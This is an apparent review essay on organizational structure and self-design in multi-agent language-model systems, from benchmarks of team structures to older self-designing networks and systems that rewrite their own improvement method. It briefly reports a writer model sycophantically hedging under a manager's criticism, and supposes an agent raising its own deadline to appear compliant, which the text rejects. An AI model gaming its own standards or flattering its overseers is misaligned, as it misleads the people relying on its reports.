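Computer scientists have defined what an organization of agents consists of, and their definitions make it easy to see whether the standard is part of it. Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier published the specification language MOISE+ in 2002. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) explains that the structural part of MOISE+ lists roles, groups and the links of acquaintance, communication or authority between them. The deontic part states what each role must or may do, and the functional part sets out the organization's goals and the plans for reaching them.

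Two recent definitions for language-model teams have no such part. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define an agent system as

*S = (A, E, C, Ω)*

where *A* is the set of agents, *E* the environment they share, *C* the pattern of communication and *Ω* the policy for directing the agents and combining their work. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, define an organization as

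*O = (R, μ, κ, ρ)*

where *R* is the set of roles, *μ* assigns a model to each role, *κ* is the way the members coordinate, and *ρ* marks who is responsible for the work, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult or inform. The options for *κ* come from Henry Mintzberg's *The Structuring of Organizations* (1979), and include direct supervision, informal mutual adjustment and standard procedures.

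In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) put the goal in a separate formula. They call an organizational principle *H* constructive if it beats a baseline principle *H₀* on average over a set of tasks, or E[*R*(*S*; *H*)] > E[*R*(*S*; *H₀*)], where *R* is the performance metric. In their comparison of firms with agent systems, management sets a firm's goals, and the user or provider sets the agents' goals. A designer can change every term of *S* or *O* in search of a better fit without changing *R*.

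### Five structures on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose answers the program simply joins together;
- a centralized team, in which one agent (the orchestrator) assigns the work and checks it;
- a decentralized team, in which all the agents debate with one another;
- a hybrid team, which has an orchestrator and some direct links between workers.

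The experiments used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every structure had the same tools and task instructions and a matched computing budget. The experiments covered 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, across six benchmarks. The table gives the average score of the single agent and the relative change for the best and worst teams.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
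|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
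| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The average effect of using a team was close to zero, at −0.3%, but the differences between tasks fit contingency theory. In the financial task, one agent can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third assesses operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps, each dependent on the one before. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the object. The centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, which left less of the budget for crafting. Kim and colleagues rated the two benchmarks as almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the difference in results probably comes from how well the work divides.

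They also found that teams stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), reports that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of the configurations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and calls it a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. That description seems right, because on average the decentralized team helped on WorkBench, where the single agent scored well above 45%, and the centralized team did harm on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored well below it.

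The statistical model behind these findings is better at ranking structures than at explaining scores. It picked the best structure in 87% of the cases held back for testing, but it accounted for only 37.3% of the variation in held-out scores. A simpler model based only on the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounted for 36.0%. The results on errors also need careful reading because they depend on the measure. An estimate from the agents' logs found that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times, but the share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for a single agent.

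Other tests also find that using a team of agents is not always worthwhile. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that leading coding agents lost nearly half their capability when working in pairs. According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, a comparison at equal computing budgets showed that most of the apparent advantage of teams came from the extra computation they use, though with important exceptions.

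The budget also matters in the second experiment by Wu and colleagues. They built a team around a coordinator that splits up the task, assigns specialists and limits who talks to whom, and tested it on five web applications. The team completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, a framework that gives agents the roles of a software company, but it used four times as many tokens. The team's lead was smaller against Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which used about as many tokens. In that comparison, the team completed 85.7% and Claude Code 82.0%, and the team took about a third longer.

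A designer who accepts the contingency view can fit the structure to each job in advance. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a method in which a person or a language model designs a tree of managers based on the task description and the available workers' abilities. A large job may get teams of teams, while a simple one may get a single manager.

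### A manager who can send work back

Software for agent teams often includes a manager agent that can reject a worker's output and order a revision. Agachan and colleagues call this loop-back authority. They wanted to isolate its effect, since earlier comparisons had changed prompts, roles and tools along with the hierarchy.

Each team of agents wrote a business report on a gaming laptop from its specifications and customer reviews. The team had a researcher to retrieve the data, an analyst to look for patterns, a writer, a critic to check the claims, and a manager. For each of 43 laptops, models were randomly assigned to these roles from a pool of five, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team then ran twice with the same models in the same roles, once as a hierarchy and once as a flat team, for a total of 86 runs. In the hierarchy, the manager could send work back at most twice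 per report, and the worker had to revise it. In the flat team, the manager passed the work along and could only comment on it.

Five models scored every report from 1 to 5. Utility combined practical usefulness, analysis of causes and strategic depth, and writing clarity combined structure, coherence and conciseness.

| Average per report | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 4.72 | 4.62 |
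| Strategic depth (part of utility) | 4.70 | 4.56 |
| Conciseness (part of clarity) | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.30 | 5.03 |
| Length in words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Tokens used | 49,370 | 74,781 |
| Time in seconds | 210 | 282 |

The flat teams scored higher on utility (*d* = 0.42, *p* = 0.009) and on writing clarity (*d* = 0.34, *p* = 0.030), where *d* is the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Both gaps were small in absolute terms, at about 0.09 points. The hierarchical teams' reports contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", and took 51.5% more tokens to produce, although they were no longer than the flat teams' reports.

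The drafts show that the hedging came from revision. The hierarchical writer's first draft was indistinguishable from the flat team's report in hedging, vocabulary and length. In the 31 runs where the writer revised, its second draft contained 1.95 more hedges per 1,000 words than its first, and the typical revision kept 88% of the earlier text. The writer qualified its claims without changing its analysis. Each order to revise was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity, but that estimate is less certain because the manager chose which drafts to send back and may have chosen the weak ones. The estimate also halves without the three runs in which the manager asked for a third revision. In the 11 runs where the manager never used its authority, the hierarchical reports scored slightly higher than the flat ones, but the difference is too small to mean much in so few cases.

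The result for utility holds when any one of the five judges is left out, but the result for clarity depends on which judges are included. Two human raters also compared the reports for 20 laptops, but their judgments were inconclusive. Together they preferred the flat report in 21 of 39 decisions, and they disagreed with each other.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of authority from that of revision, because the flat teams never revised anything. A request from a colleague might have produced the same hedging. The two managers also differed in what they read, since one saw all the work so far after every step and the other saw only the latest piece. Agachan and colleagues sensibly recommend giving a manager this authority only when it can verify the work, but their data do not test this. The checkable part of the task was so easy that 85 of the 86 reports gave every specification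 correctly, which left almost nothing for a manager to catch.

### The opposite result

In *OrgAgent*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that hierarchy usually helped. They organized their agents like a company, in three layers. At the top, a chief executive officer, a chief technology officer and a chief operating officer plan the work and decide how many other agents to involve. Below them, a drafter writes an answer, and a reviewer and a specialist join when needed. The final layer puts the answer into the required form and checks it. In the flat version, nearly all the same agents discuss the question as equals.

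They tested both versions on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages; SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text; and MuSR, which requires reasoning about long stories. In the scores below, the flat version comes first and the hierarchical version second.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 50.3 → 69.0 | 48.4 → 57.6 | 14.6 → 32.6 |
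| SQuAD 2.0 | 28.8 → 63.4 | 31.1 → 63.1 | 28.2 → 44.8 |
| MuSR | 62.5 → 64.8 | 69.0 → 59.5 | 37.4 → 34.0 |

The hierarchy beat the flat team in seven of the nine comparisons and used 46% to 79% fewer tokens in all nine. It also beat a single agent every time. On SQuAD 2.0, part of the gain may come from better control of the final answer rather than better reasoning, because systems earn credit for declining to answer when the text contains no answer.

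Agachan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difference in tasks. OrgAgent's questions have short answers that an agent can check easily, while nobody can look up whether a business report is strategically deep. This explanation fits contingency theory well, but the flat teams in the two studies also differ. In OrgAgent the flat team is a long discussion among seven agents, and the hierarchy removes most of that discussion. In the laptop experiment the flat team is a short production line, and the hierarchy adds rework. On both tasks the structure with less back-and-forth usually did better, so the results conflict less than they appear to. A designer would learn more by asking what a particular manager does, such as choosing workers, filtering messages or rejecting drafts, than by asking whether hierarchy is good for agents.

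### What changes when the workers are models

A manager's instruction tells a worker in a firm what to do. For a language model, the instruction is also part of the text from which it generates its answer, so a critical tone can affect every sentence it writes. The writer in the laptop experiment softened its claims even though it had nothing to lose by ignoring the manager. Agachan and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to comply with whoever is correcting the model, which training on human approval can instil.

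This is the opposite of what Özgecan Koçak, Daniel Levinthal and Phanish Puranam predicted for people in a 2022 model. In the model, flat teams settle on vague, averaged positions, while a leader with firm beliefs gives the group a sharper view but may end the search too early. The modeled team members respond to a leader by changing their beliefs, whereas the laptop writer changed its wording, and the hierarchy produced the vaguer reports.

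Accountability also carries over poorly. Making an employee accountable for a result may make her more careful, but labeling an agent "accountable" in its configuration file may do nothing. Chen and colleagues moved this label from one team member to another while keeping the roles and models the same. When the agents voted or debated, the program never read the label, and the small differences in scores were noise. In another method, the accountable agent writes the final answer. There, moving the label to an agent that ran on a different model raised the average score on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, from 0.34 to 0.42, but only because a different model wrote the answer. The best placement also varied with the models used. The samples were tiny, with ten questions per condition and three repetitions, but the mechanism is clear from the code.

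The most basic difference is that a developer can replace ten agents with one more capable model, while a company cannot combine ten employees into one person with a better memory. Firms divide work partly because no employee can take in all the information it requires. Kim and colleagues point out that a single agent keeps its whole history in one memory, while a team has to compress what each member knows into messages and loses some of it. As models improve, Galbraith's information argument for dividing a task gets weaker, except where the parts can run at the same time. Specialization may also weaken, since Xian and colleagues note that models do not keep very consistently to their assigned roles over long conversations.

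Child's objection, on the other hand, applies well to agent teams. The judges in the laptop experiment marked the hierarchical reports down, but a count of words like "may" cannot distinguish evasion from honest doubt. A company that has lost money on overconfident reports might want the hedges and write a rubric that rewards them, and the hierarchical team could then be the better fit. The agents in these experiments could not choose the rubric, because the researchers had fixed it before the first run.

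## Organizations that redesign themselves, human and computational

The researchers who ran those experiments also chose the structures. In organizational self-design, the members of an organization change its structure and procedures themselves while they work in it. Management scholars proposed the idea in the 1970s for firms that had trouble keeping up with change. In the 1980s computer scientists began using the term for networks of cooperating programs that rearrange their own division of labour.

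### Why outside designers fail

*Camping on Seesaws* (Hedberg, Nystrom and Starbuck, 1976) gives several reasons why the usual model of organization design, in which an outside specialist lists the problems, goes away to work out the best solution and returns to install it, tends to fail. The organization keeps changing while the specialist is away. Describing a problem to the specialist can also change it, because people may then start fixing it themselves. Sudden changes set off reactions that nobody can forecast well. And outsiders have little control over daily work, so the people who do it often begin undoing the changes as soon as the specialist leaves.

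Hedberg and colleagues concluded that designers should work on processes, meaning whatever generates an organization's behaviour. Suppose a hospital ward has trouble covering its night shifts. An outsider could write a better rota, but it would stop working when the next nurse resigned. The weekly meeting at which the nurses draw up the rota is a first-order process, and it can produce a new rota after every resignation. The nurses also need a second-order process, which improves a first-order one. For example, they could compare last month's rotas with the shifts that went uncovered to learn how to run the meeting better.

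The nurses have to carry out the second-order process themselves, because they are the ones who must learn from it. An outsider can act as a catalyst and try to influence what the article calls third-order strategies, mainly the attitudes that make people willing to keep revising their methods. The article recommends changing processes gradually and saying openly that every arrangement is temporary.

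A second-order process corresponds to the improvement procedure of an AI collective, and both can improve how a group does its task without leading it to question the task itself. For example, a second-order process could make the nurses' scheduling meeting much better at filling night shifts without prompting them to ask whether the ward should take so many patients overnight.

### Tents and palaces

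Hedberg and colleagues compared a firm with specialized jobs, clear objectives and unambiguous authority to a palace. Such a firm can be very efficient as long as its surroundings don't change. For changing conditions, they preferred a tent, a firm with overlapping duties, ambiguous authority and somewhat unclear objectives.

The article finds uses for these features, which managers usually regard as faults. Giving two units the same task lets the firm compare two ways of doing it, and unclear objectives give people a legitimate reason to argue about what the firm should be doing. The article defends inconsistency with a question: "Why behave more consistently than one's world does?" The organic firms that Burns and Stalker described also had loose roles, but the people in a tent go further and discard methods that still work adequately in order to try others.

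The owners of a palace could instead rebuild it at regular intervals, which is roughly the purpose of strategic planning. But according to the article, drafting a plan, dismantling the old structure and building the new one take so long that planners have to forecast the conditions the new one will face. A structure that relies more on forecasts contains more of their errors. Those errors are hard to correct when the parts fit together tightly, because changing one part means changing the others.

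Hedberg and colleagues described three phases in the decline of a "palace", their metaphor for a rigid organization. Success leads a firm to turn its methods into routines, and it then overlooks small changes outside. When sales fall, the managers assume the trouble is temporary and do more of what they did before. They cut advertising, training and research, and sell buildings and machines to improve the accounts. If the accounts improve, they stop looking for deeper causes.

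If the decline continues, a second phase begins, in which members lose faith in the old methods and in the leaders who stood for them. By then the firm may have enough money for only a few experiments. Few firms reach the third phase, in which new leaders look for new markets, give enterprising people discretion and avoid punishing them for taking risks.

In the first phase the firm may also give up some of its goals. The article's examples include pollution control, equal employment opportunities and job tenure. The managers drop these goals to save money, without any evidence that the goals were wrong, so this is not double-loop learning.

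### Six balances

The seesaws in the title stand for processes that an organization has to keep in balance. The article gives six rules, each of which recommends a minimal amount of something that firms usually try to maximize. The authors could equally have recommended a minimal amount of the opposite, but they thought most firms already had too much order.

| Rule | Risk of too little | Risk of too much |
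|---|---|---|
| "Cooperation requires minimal consensus" | Members cannot agree on priorities, and disputes become personal | Nobody challenges conventional assumptions |
| "Satisfaction rests upon minimal contentment" | Dissenters leave, and those who stay avoid risks | Nobody complains, so small errors grow into crises |
| "Wealth arises from minimal affluence" | The firm cannot afford a failed experiment | The firm grows complacent and stops noticing events |
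| "Goals merit minimal faith" | The firm cannot prepare for the future or tell which urgent demands matter | The firm follows a plan that events have overtaken |
| "Improvement depends on minimal consistency" | People undo what they have just achieved | Postponed changes pile up until only a revolution will do |
| "Wisdom demands minimal rationality" | Members settle conflicts on personal grounds | Analysts find elegant answers to the wrong questions |

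The rule about goals comes closest to double-loop learning. It leaves room for plans, which give firms time to prepare and reassure members that changes will turn out well. But every firm fails to predict some events, so very detailed or distant plans waste effort and discourage people from responding to what actually happens. The article therefore calls explicit plans and goals "merely images of evolving aspirations" and advises firms to stay ready to replace them and to run experiments that might prove them wrong.

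Suppose a publisher plans to sell 20,000 printed atlases a year. If it has only minimal faith in the plan, it might also try a small digital edition, even while the printed one is selling well. Schools buy the digital edition and keep asking for exercises. The publisher could treat these requests as a way to sell more atlases, or it could conclude that its aim should be to help schools teach geography and accept lower atlas sales where the two aims conflict.

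The rule about rationality is another reason firms seldom get that far. Analysts tend to check whether their measurements are accurate and their calculations efficient, but often neglect to ask whether the firm's goals are in its long-run interest.

Even in that question, the standard is the firm's own interest. Hedberg and colleagues say that members of a self-designing organization see it as a means, not an end, which would allow them to close it once it had served its purpose. Yet the stated advantage of self-design is that it maximizes long-term viability. In Ashby's terms, survival is the essential variable. A firm that follows the six rules can revise its products, plans and objectives, but none of the rules encourages it to ask whether it should keep existing.

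### From doubt to a procedure

Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist, described organizations as self-designing systems in a 1977 article. In the second edition of *The Social Psychology of Organizing* (1979), he argued that an organization should only partly trust its past experience. An organization that trusts its experience completely cannot adapt to anything new, and one that ignores it has to start from nothing each time. He proposed relying on experience in one activity while doubting it in another. For example, a shop that always sells more in December could order stock as usual, but study this December's sales as if it did not know what to expect.

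Weick later compared redesign to improvised theatre rather than architecture, where someone completes the plan before building starts. Mohrman, Mohrman and Tenkasi (1996), in *The Discipline of Organization Design*, drew on this work to argue that redesign has become continuous. They also adopted Weick's point that as an organization's parts become more diverse, people throughout it become responsible for starting a redesign.

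Susan Mohrman and Thomas Cummings turned self-design into a procedure in *Self-Designing Organizations* (1989). Members first learn about the ways an organization can work, agree on the outcomes they value, and diagnose how far the present organization falls short of them. They then design changes, leaving the details to the people who will carry them out. Finally, they put the changes into practice, assess the results, and adjust the design, returning to earlier steps if necessary.

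This procedure deals with goals more explicitly than the six balances do, because it has a step for choosing values. It produces double-loop learning only if members reconsider those values when the results disappoint them. If they return only to the design step, they are looking for a better way to achieve the values they first agreed on.

An example in Mohrman and colleagues shows why the choice of values matters. Several companies created internal markets, in which groups of experts had to fund themselves by selling their services to other parts of the company. The designers wanted to make the experts more responsive, but did not foresee that units competing for limited resources would stop sharing information and learning from each other. A company that measured only responsiveness could judge the change a success. To see the loss, its members would have to notice that they also valued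 shared learning, and assess the design by that too.

### The evidence for self-design in firms

*Camping on Seesaws* relies mainly on case studies by Hedberg and by Danny Miller and Henry Mintzberg for its account of decline. These cases can show how rigid firms behave in a crisis, but not that a tent-like organization would have avoided it. Showing that would require a comparison with loosely organized firms, including those that failed.

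Peter Grinyer and David Norburn's study of 21 companies came closest to a comparison. They found no evidence that clear roles, agreed objectives or formal planning were associated with better financial results. Better results were associated with informal communication and the use of varied information to assess the company's performance. But the sample was small, and profitability may have allowed companies to be informal rather than resulted from it. Hedberg and colleagues also cite Sten Jönsson's study of Swedish investment development companies, in which crises and unbalanced resources were major forces behind growth. Jönsson inferred that designers should build imbalances into an organization, but a company that grew through a crisis is weak evidence of how a deliberate crisis would affect others.

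The rules are also difficult to test because the authors never specify how much is minimal, so one can always say afterward that a firm that fell apart in arguments had too little consensus or that a firm that stagnated had too much. The authors admit that constant change puts inexperienced people into jobs and replaces good solutions with worse ones. They claim that the benefits of avoiding revolutions outweigh these harms, but they measure neither.

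Other researchers later questioned whether so much change was wise. Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that customers and investors favour organizations that perform reliably and can account for their actions, and that reorganizing puts both at risk. Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett (1993) found some support for this in the history of about a thousand Finnish newspapers, which were more likely to fail just after a major change, though the added risk faded with time. This is only indirect evidence against self-design, since a firm following the six balances would make many small changes to avoid major ones.

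Shona Brown and Kathleen Eisenhardt (1997) give better evidence on how loosely structured a "tent" organization should be. They studied product development in six computer firms and found that the successful ones combined clear responsibilities and priorities with a lot of communication and freedom to improvise. This finding supports seeking a balance but counts against the advice to keep authority ambiguous.

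Mohrman and colleagues, who advocated self-design, complained that research on new kinds of organization mostly described them, while managers wanted to know how to build them. They thought redesign required repeated trials, partly because it relied on "spotty design knowledge".

### Networks that organize their own work

Computer scientists could specify self-design much more precisely, because they could write down every agent, task and message. Daniel Corkill and Victor Lesser, at the University of Massachusetts, worked with a simulated network that tracked vehicles by sound. Each node had data from only part of the area, so the nodes had to combine their partial tracks.

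*Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network* (Corkill and Lesser, 1984) proposed coordinating such networks through an organizational structure that gives each node broad priorities, such as which area to concentrate on and which other nodes should receive its results. This is meta-level control, because the priorities guide the choice between tasks while the node itself decides what to do next and works out the details. Corkill's 1983 doctoral thesis proposed a framework for networks that could design such structures themselves.

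*An Organizational Self-Design Model for Organizational Change* (So and Durfee, 1993) divides self-design into four steps. An organization monitors how well its structure works, designs alternatives, evaluates them to select the best, and adopts it without interrupting the work. So and Durfee describe Corkill and Lesser's approach as top-down, meaning one powerful agent carries out these steps for the whole network. In a bottom-up approach, each agent uses local knowledge to change its own activities, and a new overall structure emerges from these changes.

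### Splitting and merging rule-based agents

*An Organizational Approach to Adaptive Production Systems* (Ishida, Yokoo and Gasser, 1990) took the bottom-up approach. Its agents were production systems, programs made of if–then rules and a memory of facts. For example, a rule might be to write a reminder if an invoice is 30 days overdue. When the facts in memory match a rule's condition, the program carries out the rule's action, which may add facts that other rules then use.

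*An Organizational Approach to Real-Time Continuous Problem Solving* (Ishida, Gasser and Yokoo, 1992) describes an organization of agents that must answer a continuous stream of requests within a time limit. Both the rate of requests and the time limit can change. The organization shares its processors with other organizations, so it cannot simply create as many agents as possible. Overloaded agents split to do more work in parallel (decomposition). When the load lightens, agents merge (composition) and free processors for other organizations.

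Suppose an agent must answer each request within ten seconds of its arrival, and each request takes four seconds of work. At first, requests arrive every five seconds, and the agent answers each in four. Then they start arriving every three seconds, and the agent falls another second behind with each one. It answers the first in four seconds, the second in five and the seventh in ten. It answers the eighth in 11 seconds, which is over the limit, so it splits.

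Each of the two new agents takes half the rules. The first works on a request for two seconds and sends its results to the second, which works for another two. Sending the message takes half a second. Together they can finish a request every two seconds, but a queue of requests was already waiting when they took over.

| Request | Arrives at | Answered at | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21 s | 32 s | 11 s |
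| 9 | 24 s | 36.5 s | 12.5 s |
| 10 | 27 s | 38.5 s | 11.5 s |
| 11 | 30 s | 40.5 s | 10.5 s |
| 12 | 33 s | 42.5 s | 9.5 s |
| 17 | 48 s | 52.5 s | 4.5 s |

The split ends the overload, but four requests miss the limit before it takes full effect. Later the rate drops to one request every ten seconds, and each agent is busy only 20% of the time. If the two agents merge, the single agent will be busy 40% of the time and answer in four seconds, since no message has to pass between agents. Merging during the rush would have overloaded the single agent, because each agent was then busy 67% of the time and their combined work was 133% of one agent's capacity.

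After a split, each agent also needs to know about the others. *Organization self-design of distributed production systems* (Ishida, Gasser and Yokoo, 1992) defines organizational knowledge as knowledge of the potential and necessary interactions among agents. In the example, the first agent might have the rule that determines whether an invoice is overdue, and the second might have the rule that writes the reminder. The first agent must then know to tell the second when an invoice is overdue. After a merger, both rules use the same memory, so no message is needed.

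Ishida and colleagues report that their method adapted well to changing demands in simulations. The number of agents and the distribution of rules among them change, but the organization as a whole keeps the same rules for answering requests, so it restructures itself without learning a new way to do the work.

### Predicting the best structure

An organization that waits until it is overloaded to redesign itself will miss some deadlines. To let a lead agent compare the options in advance, So and Durfee wanted to predict which structure would be fastest. They chose a simple test case, adding *N* numbers.

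They assumed that one agent takes *Nτ* to add *N* numbers, where *τ* is a unit of computing time, and that a message between two agents takes *δ*. In a deep tree, each agent divides its numbers into two halves and passes them to two others, until each agent at the bottom has two numbers to add. In a flat tree, one agent gives pairs of numbers directly to *N*/2 others and adds up their answers. If messages are faster than computing (*δ* < *τ*), the total times are:

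*One agent: T = Nτ*

*Deep tree: T = 2δ(log₂N − 1) + 2τ log₂N*

*Flat tree: T = 2δ + τ(N + 4)/2*

The next table gives the results for *τ* = 1 and *δ* = 0.5, with the number of agents in brackets.

| Numbers to add | One agent | Deep tree | Flat tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 (3) | 5 (3) |
| 8 | 8 | 8 (7) | 7 (5) |
| 16 | 16 | 11 (15) | 11 (9) |
| 32 | 32 | 14 (31) | 19 (17) |
| 64 | 64 | 17 (63) | 35 (33) |

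A single agent is best for adding four numbers, the flat tree for eight, and the deep tree for 32 or more. The flat tree slows down on large tasks because the agent at the top has to add up all the answers itself. When messages are slow (*δ* = 4), a different formula applies, and the deep tree takes 67 units to add 64 numbers, slightly longer than a single agent.

The model is useful because an agent can measure *N*, *τ* and *δ* while it works and recalculate when they change. So and Durfee applied the same method to Distributed Big Brother, their system for monitoring computer networks, in which agents collect information about the machines. In preliminary tests the method correctly predicted how quickly the system would respond.

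The best structure depends on what is measured. The deep tree adds 64 numbers almost four times as fast as one agent, but it uses 63 agents. As So and Durfee acknowledge, this is a limitation of their model, which measures only response time and lets the number of agents grow with the task. The subtasks were also independent and fully specified, so the agents never had to decide which ones were worth doing.

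### Paying for extra agents

Kamboj's 2009 thesis, *The Use of Organizational Self-Design to Coordinate Multiagent Systems*, supervised by Keith Decker at the University of Delaware, brought cost and quality into decisions about organizational design. The organization begins as a single agent. When a request arrives, the agent checks whether it can finish by the deadline. If it cannot, it creates another agent and delegates part of the work. An agent that has been idle for a long time may merge with another to save computing resources.

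In one example from the thesis, the first agent creates two others at time 5. One of these creates a fourth agent at time 68, and the first agent creates a fifth at time 72. The fourth and fifth agents merge at time 122. The user never specifies how many agents there should be.

Checking requests on arrival would have helped in the invoice example. When the eighth request arrived at 21 seconds, the agent could have calculated that it would not finish the request until 32 seconds, one second too late. It could then have created a copy of itself with all the rules, and the copy could have answered the request by 25 seconds. Kamboj compared these copies with specialists that handle only part of a task, and found that the better choice depends on the structure of the task, how often requests arrive and their deadlines.

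The thesis also allows for results of different quality. In one example, an agent wants to learn about physics, chemistry and biology. It could aim to read as many books as possible, or at least one on each subject. In what computer scientists call a worth-oriented domain, it would instead give each possible outcome a value, since some books are better than others, and could subtract the cost of reading them.

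An organization can use a value of this kind to decide whether to add another agent. Suppose a quick search takes three minutes and is worth six points, while a thorough one takes eight minutes and is worth ten. With a deadline of five minutes, a single agent can do only the quick search. Two agents could split the thorough search equally and finish in four minutes. The second agent is worth creating if the resources it uses are worth less than four points.

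Kamboj had to use approximate methods for decisions about reorganizing, because the best organization is extremely hard to compute and time spent reorganizing leaves agents less time for requests. In simulations of volunteer computing, where people lend their computers to scientific projects, the method did better than an existing system's simple scheduling policy, but using it in practice would have required major changes to that system.

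The thesis also reports a conflict between saving resources and surviving failures. A designer could extend the deadlines to give the organization time to recover when agents fail, but with more time, the organization uses fewer agents, which makes it more vulnerable to failures.

Hedberg and colleagues wanted firms to keep a small reserve of resources, even though it might look wasteful, so that people could experiment and recover from mistakes. An organization that removes every idle agent has no such reserve unless its designer includes one in the calculation.

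### Who may question the deadline

The computational systems did not change the tasks and standards they were given. In Ishida and colleagues' system, requests came to the agents with a time limit already set. So and Durfee started with a task and looked for the organization that would finish it fastest. In Kamboj's thesis, the user describes the problem, and the agents earn value by solving it before the deadline.

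According to *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems* (Abbas, Shaheen and Amin, 2015), research on agent organizations assumes that they have common goals outside the objectives of any individual agent. This assumption does not prevent agents from revising those goals, but it gives them no particular reason to.

A few features of these systems may look like exceptions. The time limit in Ishida and colleagues' system could change during operation, but the agents adapted to the new limit without evaluating whether it was better than the old one. A worth function lets an agent settle for a quick search when a thorough one would take too many resources, but the values of both searches stay the same. So and Durfee included self-design among the activities that an organization should monitor, but someone still has to define the formula for performance first.

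The two traditions also differ in how an organization learns that something is wrong. In *Camping on Seesaws*, complaints and arguments can reveal problems that no formal measure covers. Suppose a faulty record causes the invoice system to send reminders to customers who have already paid. Clerks who answered the angry phone calls would probably ask why the company cared so much about sending reminders quickly. Agents that monitor only response time would split during a busy period to send the mistaken reminders on time.

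There was a good reason to keep the deadline fixed, though. If the overloaded agent in the example could have raised its own limit from 10 seconds to 20, it would have met the new limit for the first 17 requests without creating a second agent, and it could have raised the limit again as the queue grew. This would be no better than the declining firm that gives up pollution control to improve its accounts. Agents need to know something about a deadline's purpose before they can usefully question it, such as whether customers who wait 20 seconds give up. None of these systems gave its agents that information.

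## Agent systems that rewrite their structure and their own method of improvement

The self-designing networks of the 1980s and 1990s could reorganize in only a few ways, such as splitting an overloaded agent or merging two idle ones. A language model can edit any text, including another agent's instructions, the code that passes messages between agents, and the program that proposes the next edit. Since 2024, researchers have used this ability to build systems that search for better agent teams, and a few of these systems also rewrite their own search method.

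### The common algorithm

Most of these systems work in roughly the same way:

1. The search starts with an archive of one or more designs. A design is the text and code that make up an agent or a team, including its roles, instructions, tools and links.
2. A selection rule picks a design from the archive as the parent.
3. The improvement procedure reads the parent and the records of earlier results, and writes a changed copy.
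4. The copy attempts a set of tasks.
5. The evaluator scores the results.
6. The copy joins the archive with its score, in many systems as long as it runs without crashing.
7. The search returns to step 2. When the budget runs out, it outputs the design with the highest score.

In mathematical terms, the system is looking for the design

*d̂ = arg max E[f(d, q)]*

where *d* ranges over a set of possible designs *D*, *q* is a task from a collection *Q*, and *f* scores how well design *d* did on task *q*. E stands for the average over tasks, and "arg max" for the design that makes this average highest. Each round produces a new design *d′* from a parent *p* and the archive *A*:

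*d′ = I(p, A)*

Here *I* is the improvement procedure. The system controls only some of these symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | Can the system change it? |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | The design of the agent or team | Yes |
| *A* | The archive | It adds entries, but people usually write the rule for choosing parents |
| *I* | The improvement procedure | In a few systems |
| *D* | The designs it is able to write | No, people choose the format or programming language |
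| *Q* | The tasks | No |
| *f* | The scoring function | No, though a fixed formula may update it |

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar notation and gives the improvement procedure its own version number. It points out that a system can keep producing better agents without changing how it produces them.

Always choosing the best design as the parent would leave the search stuck whenever that design had no easy improvements left. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore give each design a weight that rises with its score and falls with the number of working copies it has already produced:

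*w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)*

Here *α* is the design's score, *m* is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and *n* is the number of working copies. A design's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds four designs.

| Design | Score | Working copies | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 4 | 0.146 | 20.5% |
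| B | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 35.1% |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | 0.269 | 37.7% |
| D | 0.20 | 0 | 0.047 | 6.7% |

Design C is the most likely parent, even though it ranks only third, because the search has not yet tried to build on it. The rule lets the search accept a loss now for a possible gain later, but *f* measures both.

### From EURISKO to the Darwin Gödel Machine

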